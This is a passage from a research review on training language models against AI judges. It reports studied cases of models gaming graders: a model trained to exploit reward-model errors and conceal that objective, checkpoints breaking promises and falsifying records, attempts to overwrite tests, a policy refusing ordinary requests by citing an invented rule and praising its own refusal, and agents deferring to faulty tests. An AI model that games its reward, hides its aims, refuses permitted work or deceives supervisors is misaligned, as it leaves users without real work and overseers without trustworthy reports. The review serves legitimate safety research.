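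In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by older software, with the labels correct, swapped or missing. When the labels were swapped, the judges' explanations shifted to fit the false labels, even on pairs where the verdict stayed the same. The paper calls this rationalisation bias. Its best remedy is to have the judge write notes with quoted evidence, lock those notes, and then score from them alone.

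Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies on medical and scientific questions using judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. The policies never read the critiques. Giving the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, though usually by a small margin, and the critique agreed with the verdict more often in seven of eight settings. One possible reason is that when a weak judge writes a bad critique first, the critique makes its verdict worse. A critique written after the verdict cannot have caused it, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the critique gives the real reason for the verdict.

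A better check is to act on the explanation and see whether the result changes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested language models this way on their explanations of why rule systems, such as eligibility rules for public housing, refused an applicant. One family is barred both because it has too many assets and because it owns a suitable home. The explanation truthfully cites the assets but omits the home, so a family that reduces its assets and reapplies is refused again. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated a true reason for a refusal with several causes, an applicant who changed everything the explanation cited would still have been refused.

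Fixing one of several faults will usually raise a score from 1 to 10 a little, but a pass-or-fail reward can behave like the housing rules. If a story has two fatal faults and the critique mentions only one, a revision that follows the advice still earns 0, and the policy gets no credit for the improvement. Acting on a critique and scoring again can show that the advice raises the score, but adding sensory detail in the piano example also passes that test.

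### Training a model to please reward models

Even incomplete critiques will give the policy some information about its judge. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic shows what a model can learn to do with such information. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make. These included overrating recipes that contain chocolate, Python code that names variables in an unidiomatic style, and poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. The researchers then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages.

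In the first stage, the model learned to predict synthetic documents that discussed these errors, including food blogs, paper abstracts and company memos. Many cited a fictional Oxford study. This stage taught the model that the errors existed, without training it to exploit them. In the second stage, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that made those 47 errors. They left out the other five, including the preference for poems about themselves, and removed any imitation examples where one of those five could have applied.

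After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the errors about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. During the second stage, exploitation rose substantially, both for the 47 errors it was rewarded for exploiting and for the five it was not. The same second stage without the documents led to much less exploitation. The model needed both information about what reward models score highly and rewards for acting on such information.

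Another test more closely resembles reading a critique. The researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a new grader error, such as favoring unnecessary code blocks. They then asked about a different article. When asked how a new solar panel improved on older ones, the trained model put its answer in an unnecessary code block. To rule out general suggestibility, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model adopted preferences that the articles attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero for the original model and after training on the documents, then rose throughout the second stage. By the end, a single description of a grader's preference could change the model's next answer without further training.

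The model sometimes revealed its objective when asked, so the researchers also trained it to conceal the objective. Three teams of auditors with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective. A fourth team, which could only query the model, failed to discover it. Asking a policy whether it is writing for its judge may therefore reveal little, at least if training has penalised an honest answer.

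Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler training method, direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The model again exploited errors held out from that training. It generalised worse when they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers. This result is slightly awkward for learning from critiques, because Song and colleagues improved task performance by also pushing the policy away from bad revisions. The contrast between good and bad answers may help a policy learn its grader as well as its task, but one comparison on one model isn't enough to tell.

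These experiments show that a model can learn the general lesson "do what the reward model likes" and apply it to preferences it has only read about. They show little about how often this happens by accident. Marks and colleagues rewarded the model for exploiting errors, and the documents labelled them as errors. By contrast, a reasonable judge mostly rewards better stories, and its critiques present its tastes as faults in the story.

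### Documents about reward hacking

Other work at Anthropic seems at first to contradict the finding that documents alone changed nothing. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents without demonstrations, one in which Claude often games its rewards and one in which it never does. Training their largest model on the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% of responses to 9.1%, and explicit reasoning about maximising reward from 0.5% to 7.3%. Training it on the second set lowered reward hacking to 3.5%. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder ones persisted. Hu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and one of their models showed no increase.

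The most likely explanation for the difference is that the documents in Marks and colleagues' hidden-objectives experiment described what reward models reward, while those of Hu and colleagues described how Claude behaves, which a model can imitate. Hu and colleagues also started from pretrained models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, unlike Marks and colleagues. Telling a policy that its judge likes sensory detail gives it the kind of information Marks and colleagues supplied, so by itself this may do little until training rewards the policy for using it.

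### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Marks and colleagues set out to build a model that pleased its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency where nobody had deliberately instilled it. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A reward-seeker and a model that serves its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour shifted accordingly. They used synthetic documents because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

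Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please its grader. A model that learns its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, may start writing them to please the grader or because it infers that users want them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it started using comprehensions.

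Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. They fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the other party prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy gets the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of the model's programs that have feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. If one copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs when the grader likes them, and the other in 30% when the grader dislikes them, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the other party would have a negative gap. To average over several features, the researchers use log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

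They tested the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. Three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had each learned to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for each version. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the user-pleasing version, which appeared to favor the grader slightly.

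A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

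Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When two of those parties conflicted in the documents, the gaps between them changed much less. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and weaker or mixed on some others.

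They also tested behavior with higher stakes than Python style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

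In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. A second test, in which the model can falsify records, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. So learning that the grader favored finishing the task changed little, while learning that it favored honesty nearly stopped the deception. A reward-seeking policy would readily follow critiques that condemned lying, but only while it believed that a judge who wrote such critiques was scoring it.

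The evidence for the rise over training comes from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, so a gap of zero in another model might mean only that the documents had failed.

### Thinking about the grader

Over the same o3 run, the model also reasoned more about graders in its own words. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario that the model's task presents, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. In alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which the model remarked on being in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. Metagaming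 more broadly also rose in capability tests, in at least one of them without the model's reasoning getting longer.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces this to a conflict between an instruction and a hint that disobeying the instruction earns reward. Later checkpoints followed the hint more often, even when they had to decode it from a deliberately unreadable programming language. They did not follow it when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". When warned that people would review the reasoning behind any violation, the late checkpoint sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

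Metagaming on its own is weak evidence of reward-seeking. Critics have objected that the category is vague. Any capable model infers something about where its prompt came from, and thinking about who wrote a test isn't misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming does no harm in itself, and in one of their tests it grew with no net increase in misaligned actions. The grader gap avoids these problems because it measures what the model does.

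Another objection is that much apparent reward-seeking is habit. Some models exaggerate their success even after acknowledging a user's request to stop. A model pursuing approval would adapt, so the exaggeration looks more like a habit that once earned reward. Habit doesn't fully explain the contrastive experiments, though, because behaviour in them changed with beliefs about the grader. Both accounts can be true of the same model. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that varies with the situation, and it may be strong on tasks that resemble training and weak in ordinary use. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 fit a modest version of the worry that models learn their judge. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader lowered its training reward, but mostly by removing habits of style and presentation that graders encourage.

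The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training. Later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% in the record-falsifying test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the larger drop means the model stopped thinking about oversight or just stopped writing about it. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a finished product, already had a grader gap of 33 points, but that gap concerned a harmless choice of Python style. The evidence about honesty comes only from the unfinished checkpoints.

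### Would critiques teach the same lesson?

The experiments that instilled beliefs about graders used invented documents or an article in the prompt. None trained a policy on its own judge's critiques, and critiques differ from those texts in ways that could make critiques either safer or riskier.

Unlike a document that states a general rule about graders, a critique might say only that one story lacks sensory detail. The policy might take this at face value, wrongly learn that good stories need more sensory detail, and apply this to every story regardless of who was judging. This mistake about quality would make its writing worse, but the policy wouldn't be reward-seeking.

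Critiques, however, contain much more information about the judge than a few news articles do. The policy may read thousands of them from the same judge, each with a reward, so it gets the information together with an incentive to use it. Marks and colleagues found that the general tendency to please reward models came from this combination. Feedback modelling goes furthest in teaching the policy about its judge, since it trains the policy directly to predict what the judge will write.

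A direct test would train two copies of a policy against the same judge, show critiques to only one, and stop both at the same score. Researchers could then measure each copy's grader gap, using some documents in which a new story judge dislikes description and readers enjoy it, and others in which the judge likes it and readers don't. A larger gap in the copy that read critiques would show that the critiques had taught it to follow its judge. The two copies would need to have equal scores and similar amounts of training, because the o3 run suggests that reinforcement learning can widen the gap by itself.

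## What happens when a model keeps revising to satisfy a judge?

Training two copies of a policy takes a lot of compute. Researchers can study critiques with less by keeping the weights fixed and having a model revise the same piece of writing several times for one judge. Reward hacking can also arise during these revisions, and researchers call this in-context reward hacking. Agents that draft, criticise and redraft before answering could reward hack in this way in ordinary use.

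### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration, though its models are now long out of date. It started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both author and judge. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original.

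The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings and 92 sequences per model. The researchers hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence. A fresh judge (the same model with the same rubric but no history) also scored every version.

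With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, so the gap wasn't simply due to GPT-3.5 being bad at grading essays. Grammar and punctuation were the only criterion on which both the human scores and the judge's scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores rose in the later rounds.

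The gap also depended on what each role could see:

| Earlier rounds the author saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and humans (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not significant |

An example in the paper's appendix illustrates how scores can inflate. A student's essay describes a rainy morning when most of a choral speaking team skipped practice. The judge gives it 5 for detail and writes that it lacks vivid sensory description. The revision adds almost none. It keeps the wind, the rain and the muddy trousers, and replaces "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment". The judge then praises the vivid sensory descriptions and raises the detail score to 8. It also recommends deeper reflection, so the author adds two earnest sentences about leadership after the student's joke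 ending, and the depth score rises from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returns the essay unchanged, and the detail score drops from 9 to 7.

### Shared misreadings or shared history

Pan and colleagues propose that two copies of one model misread the rubric in the same way. When the author makes a change that lowers quality, the judge misses the problem too and scores the change as an improvement. This can't be the full explanation, because the fresh judge was also a copy of the same model and its scores stayed near the humans'. Pan and colleagues therefore think the shared history also contributes. As the dialogue grows, the instructions that distinguish author from judge make up less of what each copy reads, and the two may drift towards the same misreading.

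The choral essay suggests a simpler explanation: a judge gives credit when a revision appears to follow its advice. But when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one, the judge could also see its own advice, and the gap was not significant. Neither explanation fits the results neatly. The results are also less certain than they look in the table, because each setting had only 23 sequences and a modest gap could easily have gone undetected.

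*Cross-Context Review* (2026) also provides evidence that history matters. It reports that a model reviews its own work better in a new session than when it reviews the work again in the same session. But the reviews in the two conditions were in different languages, which may account for some of the difference.

Unlike the judge in the loop, the fresh judge also never sent its scores or comments to the author, so its agreement with the humans doesn't show that a judge without a memory would stay accurate if the author were revising to satisfy it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran something close to that test. Six models translated text, then criticised and revised their own translations for up to ten rounds, seeing only the latest round at each step. Their scores for their own work still drifted upwards. Compared with one graduate student's annotations, GPT-4 overrated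 its translations from Yoruba by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale at the start and by 14.6 after ten rounds. It found no errors in one final version that read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", although the correct translation is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic.

Part of the drift probably came from a rule that kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Such a rule favours translations the model overrates, with or without critiques. When Xu and colleagues simply had Llama 2 7B generate a set of translations and pick the translation it scored highest, its overrating grew from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of methods that select answers by score, true quality must eventually fall as selection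 gets stronger.

Pan and colleagues never tried a different model as the judge, so their experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing a history. Later work suggests that a different model helps only sometimes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma model on school mathematics problems, with Gemma itself as the judge. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from about 65% to over 80%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. The researchers then gave the answers from two of those runs to a Qwen model. The share of wrong answers that Qwen accepted rose from 35% to over 60%, although Gemma had never trained against it. The two models evidently shared some weaknesses despite coming from different companies.

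A judge closely related to the policy model is an even less promising replacement. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, compared a GPT judge's scores with human ratings and found that the judge overrated its own texts and those of its sibling models about equally. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most judges overrated related models, especially on programming tasks. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such favouritism among the judges it tested.

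Giving the judge independent information seems to help more reliably than switching to a different model. The researchers who trained Gemma also tried a Qwen verifier that solved each problem without seeing Gemma's answer. It accepted only about one wrong answer in 200, and training did not change that. Xu and colleagues got better translations when the critic model could see a correct translation, even though it marked errors without correcting them. The piano story has no correct version for a critic to consult.

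### Side effects that the judge does not score

A judge that accurately measures its criteria can also steer a model towards bad work if those criteria leave something out. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024), a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The study used simulated rather than real people. Clearing the judge's memory would not help, because a fresh judge of engagement would not measure toxicity either. The remedy is to score toxicity, but the developer has to think of it first.

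### Newer models

Models from 2025 still give up good answers to satisfy bad feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 184 programming problems with some faulty tests, made by swapping the expected outputs of two correct ones. The models saw one failing test per turn, and all six became less accurate over the turns. Claude's accuracy kept falling, although it kept rising on the same kind of problem with correct tests. GPT-5 tended to break its program to satisfy a faulty test and then repair it when a correct test failed.

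Crude cheating, such as writing the expected output directly into the program, was fairly rare. Most models more often reinterpreted the problem so that the faulty test made sense. Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable, because a test is normally good evidence of what a programmer wants, and a model that defers to it may be trying to do the task. But the model still writes a worse program that satisfies the feedback, and the same deference would lead a writer to accept a critic's mistaken reading of the plot.

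A model's output can get worse over many rounds of revision even when it isn't trying to please a judge. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers and revised it ten times. With no judge involved in the revisions, the model decided what analysis was missing, wrote code to do it, and updated the advice. Crop scientists and language models then scored every version from 1 to 7, without knowing which round it came from.

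| Raters | First version | Best version | After ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| 14 language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The early revisions helped by replacing vague advice with specific temperatures and water depths. The later ones made the advice longer and added economic recommendations without cost data to support them. A fall in human scores after several rounds, like the one in the essay experiment, is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking by itself, and the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores is stronger evidence.

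The language models in this study were all fresh judges, but they still rated the final version above the first, while the crop scientists rated it well below the first. The models also gave the unsupported economic advice close to full marks. However, they ranked the rounds in roughly the same order as the experts, so a developer may be able to use a fresh judge to decide when to stop revising, even if its scores are too high.

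Revising for a judge can also produce real improvement. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise 30 machine-learning papers, most of them rejected by a conference, over five rounds. The system could run new experiments and remembered all its earlier drafts and reviews, while its AI reviewer read each version afresh. This reviewer's average score was 1.16 points higher for each paper's best revision than for the original. Scores from Stanford Reviewer, a judge whose comments the system never saw, rose by 0.65.

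The two reviewers use their scales differently, so the smaller gain from the second does not necessarily mean that nearly half the original gain was specific to the first. Stanford Reviewer gave 20 of the 30 original papers scores between 5 and 5.75, so a rise of 0.65 is large by its standards. Both gains are also somewhat inflated, because picking the best of several noisy scores produces a gain even if nothing has improved. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. This is more informative than the scores, because if the system had mainly been learning to persuade the reviewer without improving the papers, objections about novelty should have been among the easiest to remove by rewording the introduction.

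Human graders also saw improvement in *ARISE* (2025), in which a system revised survey papers to meet a rubric. Four experts' average score for five of these papers rose from 70.2 to 83.7 out of 100. The experts used the same rubric that guided the revisions, so their scores would not reflect any fault the rubric left out.

### Writing in the judge's vocabulary

In production systems, the text being revised is often an agent's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser, itself a language model, that rewrites the instructions of contract-review agents to raise their scores. One agent had to flag unacceptable clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. Nobody told the optimiser about this weighting, but it wrote instructions that made the agent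 wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

Wahi calls the gain purely lexical. That may be slightly too harsh, because this kind of judge had also failed correct explanations for lacking a standard phrase. Some of the new passes may therefore have been deserved, but the boilerplate didn't make the explanations any better. The equivalent in fiction would be a heroine remarking on the "sensory richness" of her father's piano, which adds the phrase without making the description any richer.

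Critiques enter the same system through a second judge, which reviews each proposed change to the instructions. If it rejects a change, the optimiser reads its objections and can try again, up to three times, while remembering what the judge disliked before. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better aimed at this judge. Six changes that the second judge approved turned out to lower the agents' results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These are single runs with one family of models, mostly on fewer than 20 cases, so they say little about how often such failures happen. (Prompt optimisers have other ways to game a judge, which matter more when the policy never reads the critiques.)

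### What should carry over to training

A model's tendency to exploit a judge's persistent errors should carry over from revision to training, since changing the weights is another way to search for high scores. The Gemma experiment already shows this happening. The effects of gaps in the criteria should carry over too, because a score based only on engagement doesn't penalize toxicity, whether it is used to train a policy or to revise a tweet.

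Training can make a model defer more to feedback. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to repair programs using correct test results, the number of errors it made by following faulty tests rose from 229 to 855. Some increase was likely, because a more accurate model writes more correct programs that faulty tests can lead it to break, but accuracy rose far less than these errors did. Adding faulty tests to the training data cut the number to 85 but slightly lowered accuracy on a separate set of problems. The feedback was test results, but a policy trained on mostly sound critiques might learn to trust bad ones in the same way.

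The effect of shared history may not carry over to training. In ordinary GRPO, the judge scores each answer without seeing earlier drafts. Song and colleagues' two-turn procedure likewise rewards the revised attempt for how well it meets the original request. A developer could reintroduce the problem by showing the judge the first attempt and its own critique before it scores the revision, since it might then reward the policy for appearing to follow the critique. The damage from prolonged revision also seems less relevant, because these training methods usually stop after one or two revisions, when revising still tends to help.

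Five rounds of revision optimise against a judge far less than thousands of training updates do, so a judge that is reliable in a conversation could still fail in training. What a model learns about its judge in a conversation normally disappears when the conversation ends, but with self-distillation it persists. If the judge overrates a revision, the policy then learns to write that way in its first drafts.

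## Does hiding the critiques stop a policy from gaming its judge?

Hiding the critiques does not stop a policy from gaming its judge. Researchers have repeatedly trained policies on scores alone and found that the scores rose while the quality of the work stayed the same or got worse. Hiding the critiques might still make gaming slower or less common, but that is harder to establish because hardly anyone has trained the same policy with and without access to the critiques.

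### Gaming a judge from its scores

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall in training where the policy saw no critiques, since their proxy reward models wrote none. Larger proxies gave better results. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed how much it over-optimised, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

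Language models used as judges have the same problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and it wrote no reasons. The reward was based on how likely the judge was to reply "yes" when asked if the solution was right. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters over 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on.

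| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

This policy also made no clear progress when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the flat result in the last row may be due more to the policy than to the judge. The judges caused the steep falls in the first two rows. The mistakes they accepted can look quite innocent. In one, a larger policy correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

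Results are similar for agents that operate desktop software. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares the judge's verdict on each training attempt with a rule-based check of whether the agent completed the task. With one existing judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points in 75 steps, while the rule-based pass rate rose by 5.1. With the paper's own judge, the two rates rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge checked every criterion, but the policy received only the weighted total. At regular checkpoints, the researchers had three stronger judges from different companies recheck the answers on criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit. On medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training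 judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In a typical rejected case, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or touched on the right topic without making the required claim.

They also measured how differently the policy wrote when they put the rubric in its prompt, which they never did in training. The difference shrank as training went on, so the policy came to write more as if it had read the rubric. With the weaker judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, around when the three outside judges' scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. The policy probably first learned from the scores roughly what the rubric rewarded, and then learned the judge's mistakes, which no rubric lists. This is a problem for protecting a policy by withholding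 text, because if the score depends on what the text contains, the policy can learn a good deal of it from enough scores.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that thinks at length before scoring is harder to game, using a design borrowed from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a broad mix of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and its scores stood in for true quality. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it on about 164,000 examples.

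Some of these judges learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The researchers used both kinds to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each policy received only the score, although the larger reasoning judge wrote nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning about a typical answer.

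The policies trained against judges that did not reason soon earned close to the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it, nor did a rubric written by the reference judge.

With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores also kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add text that assessed the refusal as correct. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it declined to write one and praised itself for declining. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected used this strategy, though the scores alone had made the training look like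 a success. The reference judge still scored such answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, this policy scored 89.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8%, partly by inventing extra requirements that its own answer met. The first policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark. Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and these tricks may work less well on newer judges.

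The policy learned all this without seeing its judge's reasoning. It probably found a weakness that the small judge had picked up by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. With judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without that imitation, the reference score fell as usual. If that explanation is right, the reference judge was a poor check on policies trained against judges that imitated it, because it shared those judges' weaknesses.

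Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers did not predict how training against them would turn out. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet policies trained against the two behaved completely differently.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

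A judge can have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Reinforcement learning strengthens an exploit only if the policy produces it at least occasionally and the judge rewards it when it appears. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this condition into a prediction that researchers can make before training starts. For each known loophole, they calculate

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

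where $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the share of its answers that use the loophole, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. The result is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each step.

In one run, for example, the starting policy claimed special authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems. With 256 answers per step, the exposure was about 3.3. The policy also produced empty explanations of why its answer was correct. The judge accepted those 90% of the time, but they made up only 0.6% of answers, so their exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first.

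The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mathematics problems, and judges that compared each answer with the correct one. Lyu and colleagues studied fourteen known loopholes, including a lone bracket and a bare assertion that the answer is right. Without intervention, the policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and none took hold in the three control runs. The researchers therefore added the loopholes to a short round of fine-tuning beforehand, with each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every loophole was rare in one and common in another.

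The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the loophole it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That loophole was also the one the judge accepted most often in 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in 2. Six further runs had just two planted loopholes, chosen so that exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the first loophole correctly in all six.

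The method also worked on three judges that the researchers had set aside for testing. Exploitation occurred in five of the nine runs with these judges. Exposure correctly identified the first loophole in all five, while the acceptance rate alone did so in three. An exposure threshold of about 1.9, taken from the earlier runs, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs. One of the judges, a Qwen model released in 2026, rejected nearly every loophole but accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems. The researchers correctly predicted that this would do no harm in the run where the policy rarely wrote one.

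Exposure predicts only which loophole the policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to another loophole because it was still producing that one and the judge accepted it more often. The study also tested only known loopholes in one small policy, and planting them is an artificial way to make them common.

### What a critique might add

Lyu and colleagues did not study critiques, so applying their condition to critiques is a matter of inference. A critique doesn't change how often a judge accepts an exploit. It could change how often the policy tries one. In a group of eight answers, the chance that at least one uses an exploit is

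$$1 - (1 - p)^8.$$

If the policy uses the exploit in 0.1% of its answers, about 0.8% of groups contain it. If the rate rises to 5%, about 34% do.

Suppose the judge overrates stories that end with a letter, and the policy ends one story in a thousand that way. If the policy is trained on scores alone, the optimiser will seldom have such an ending to reinforce. Now suppose the policy reads in a critique of the piano story that the last scene would be more moving as a letter from the father. It might well follow that advice in its revision, and after reading similar advice about other stories, it might start ending stories with letters unprompted.

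If the judge rewarded 60% of the letters, the curve Lyu, Zhao and Qin fitted to their experiments would put the start of exploitation at around step 1,900 for the rarer habit and around step 35 for the more common one. The first figure is far beyond their 300-step runs, and the judge scores stories rather than simply accepting or rejecting them, so only the direction deserves much weight, namely that exploitation would start sooner for the more common habit.

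The same reasoning suggests that hiding critiques should matter most when the judge prefers something that is easy to describe but rare in the policy's own writing. It should matter little for common features such as sensory detail, which the policy learns to favor from the scores anyway.

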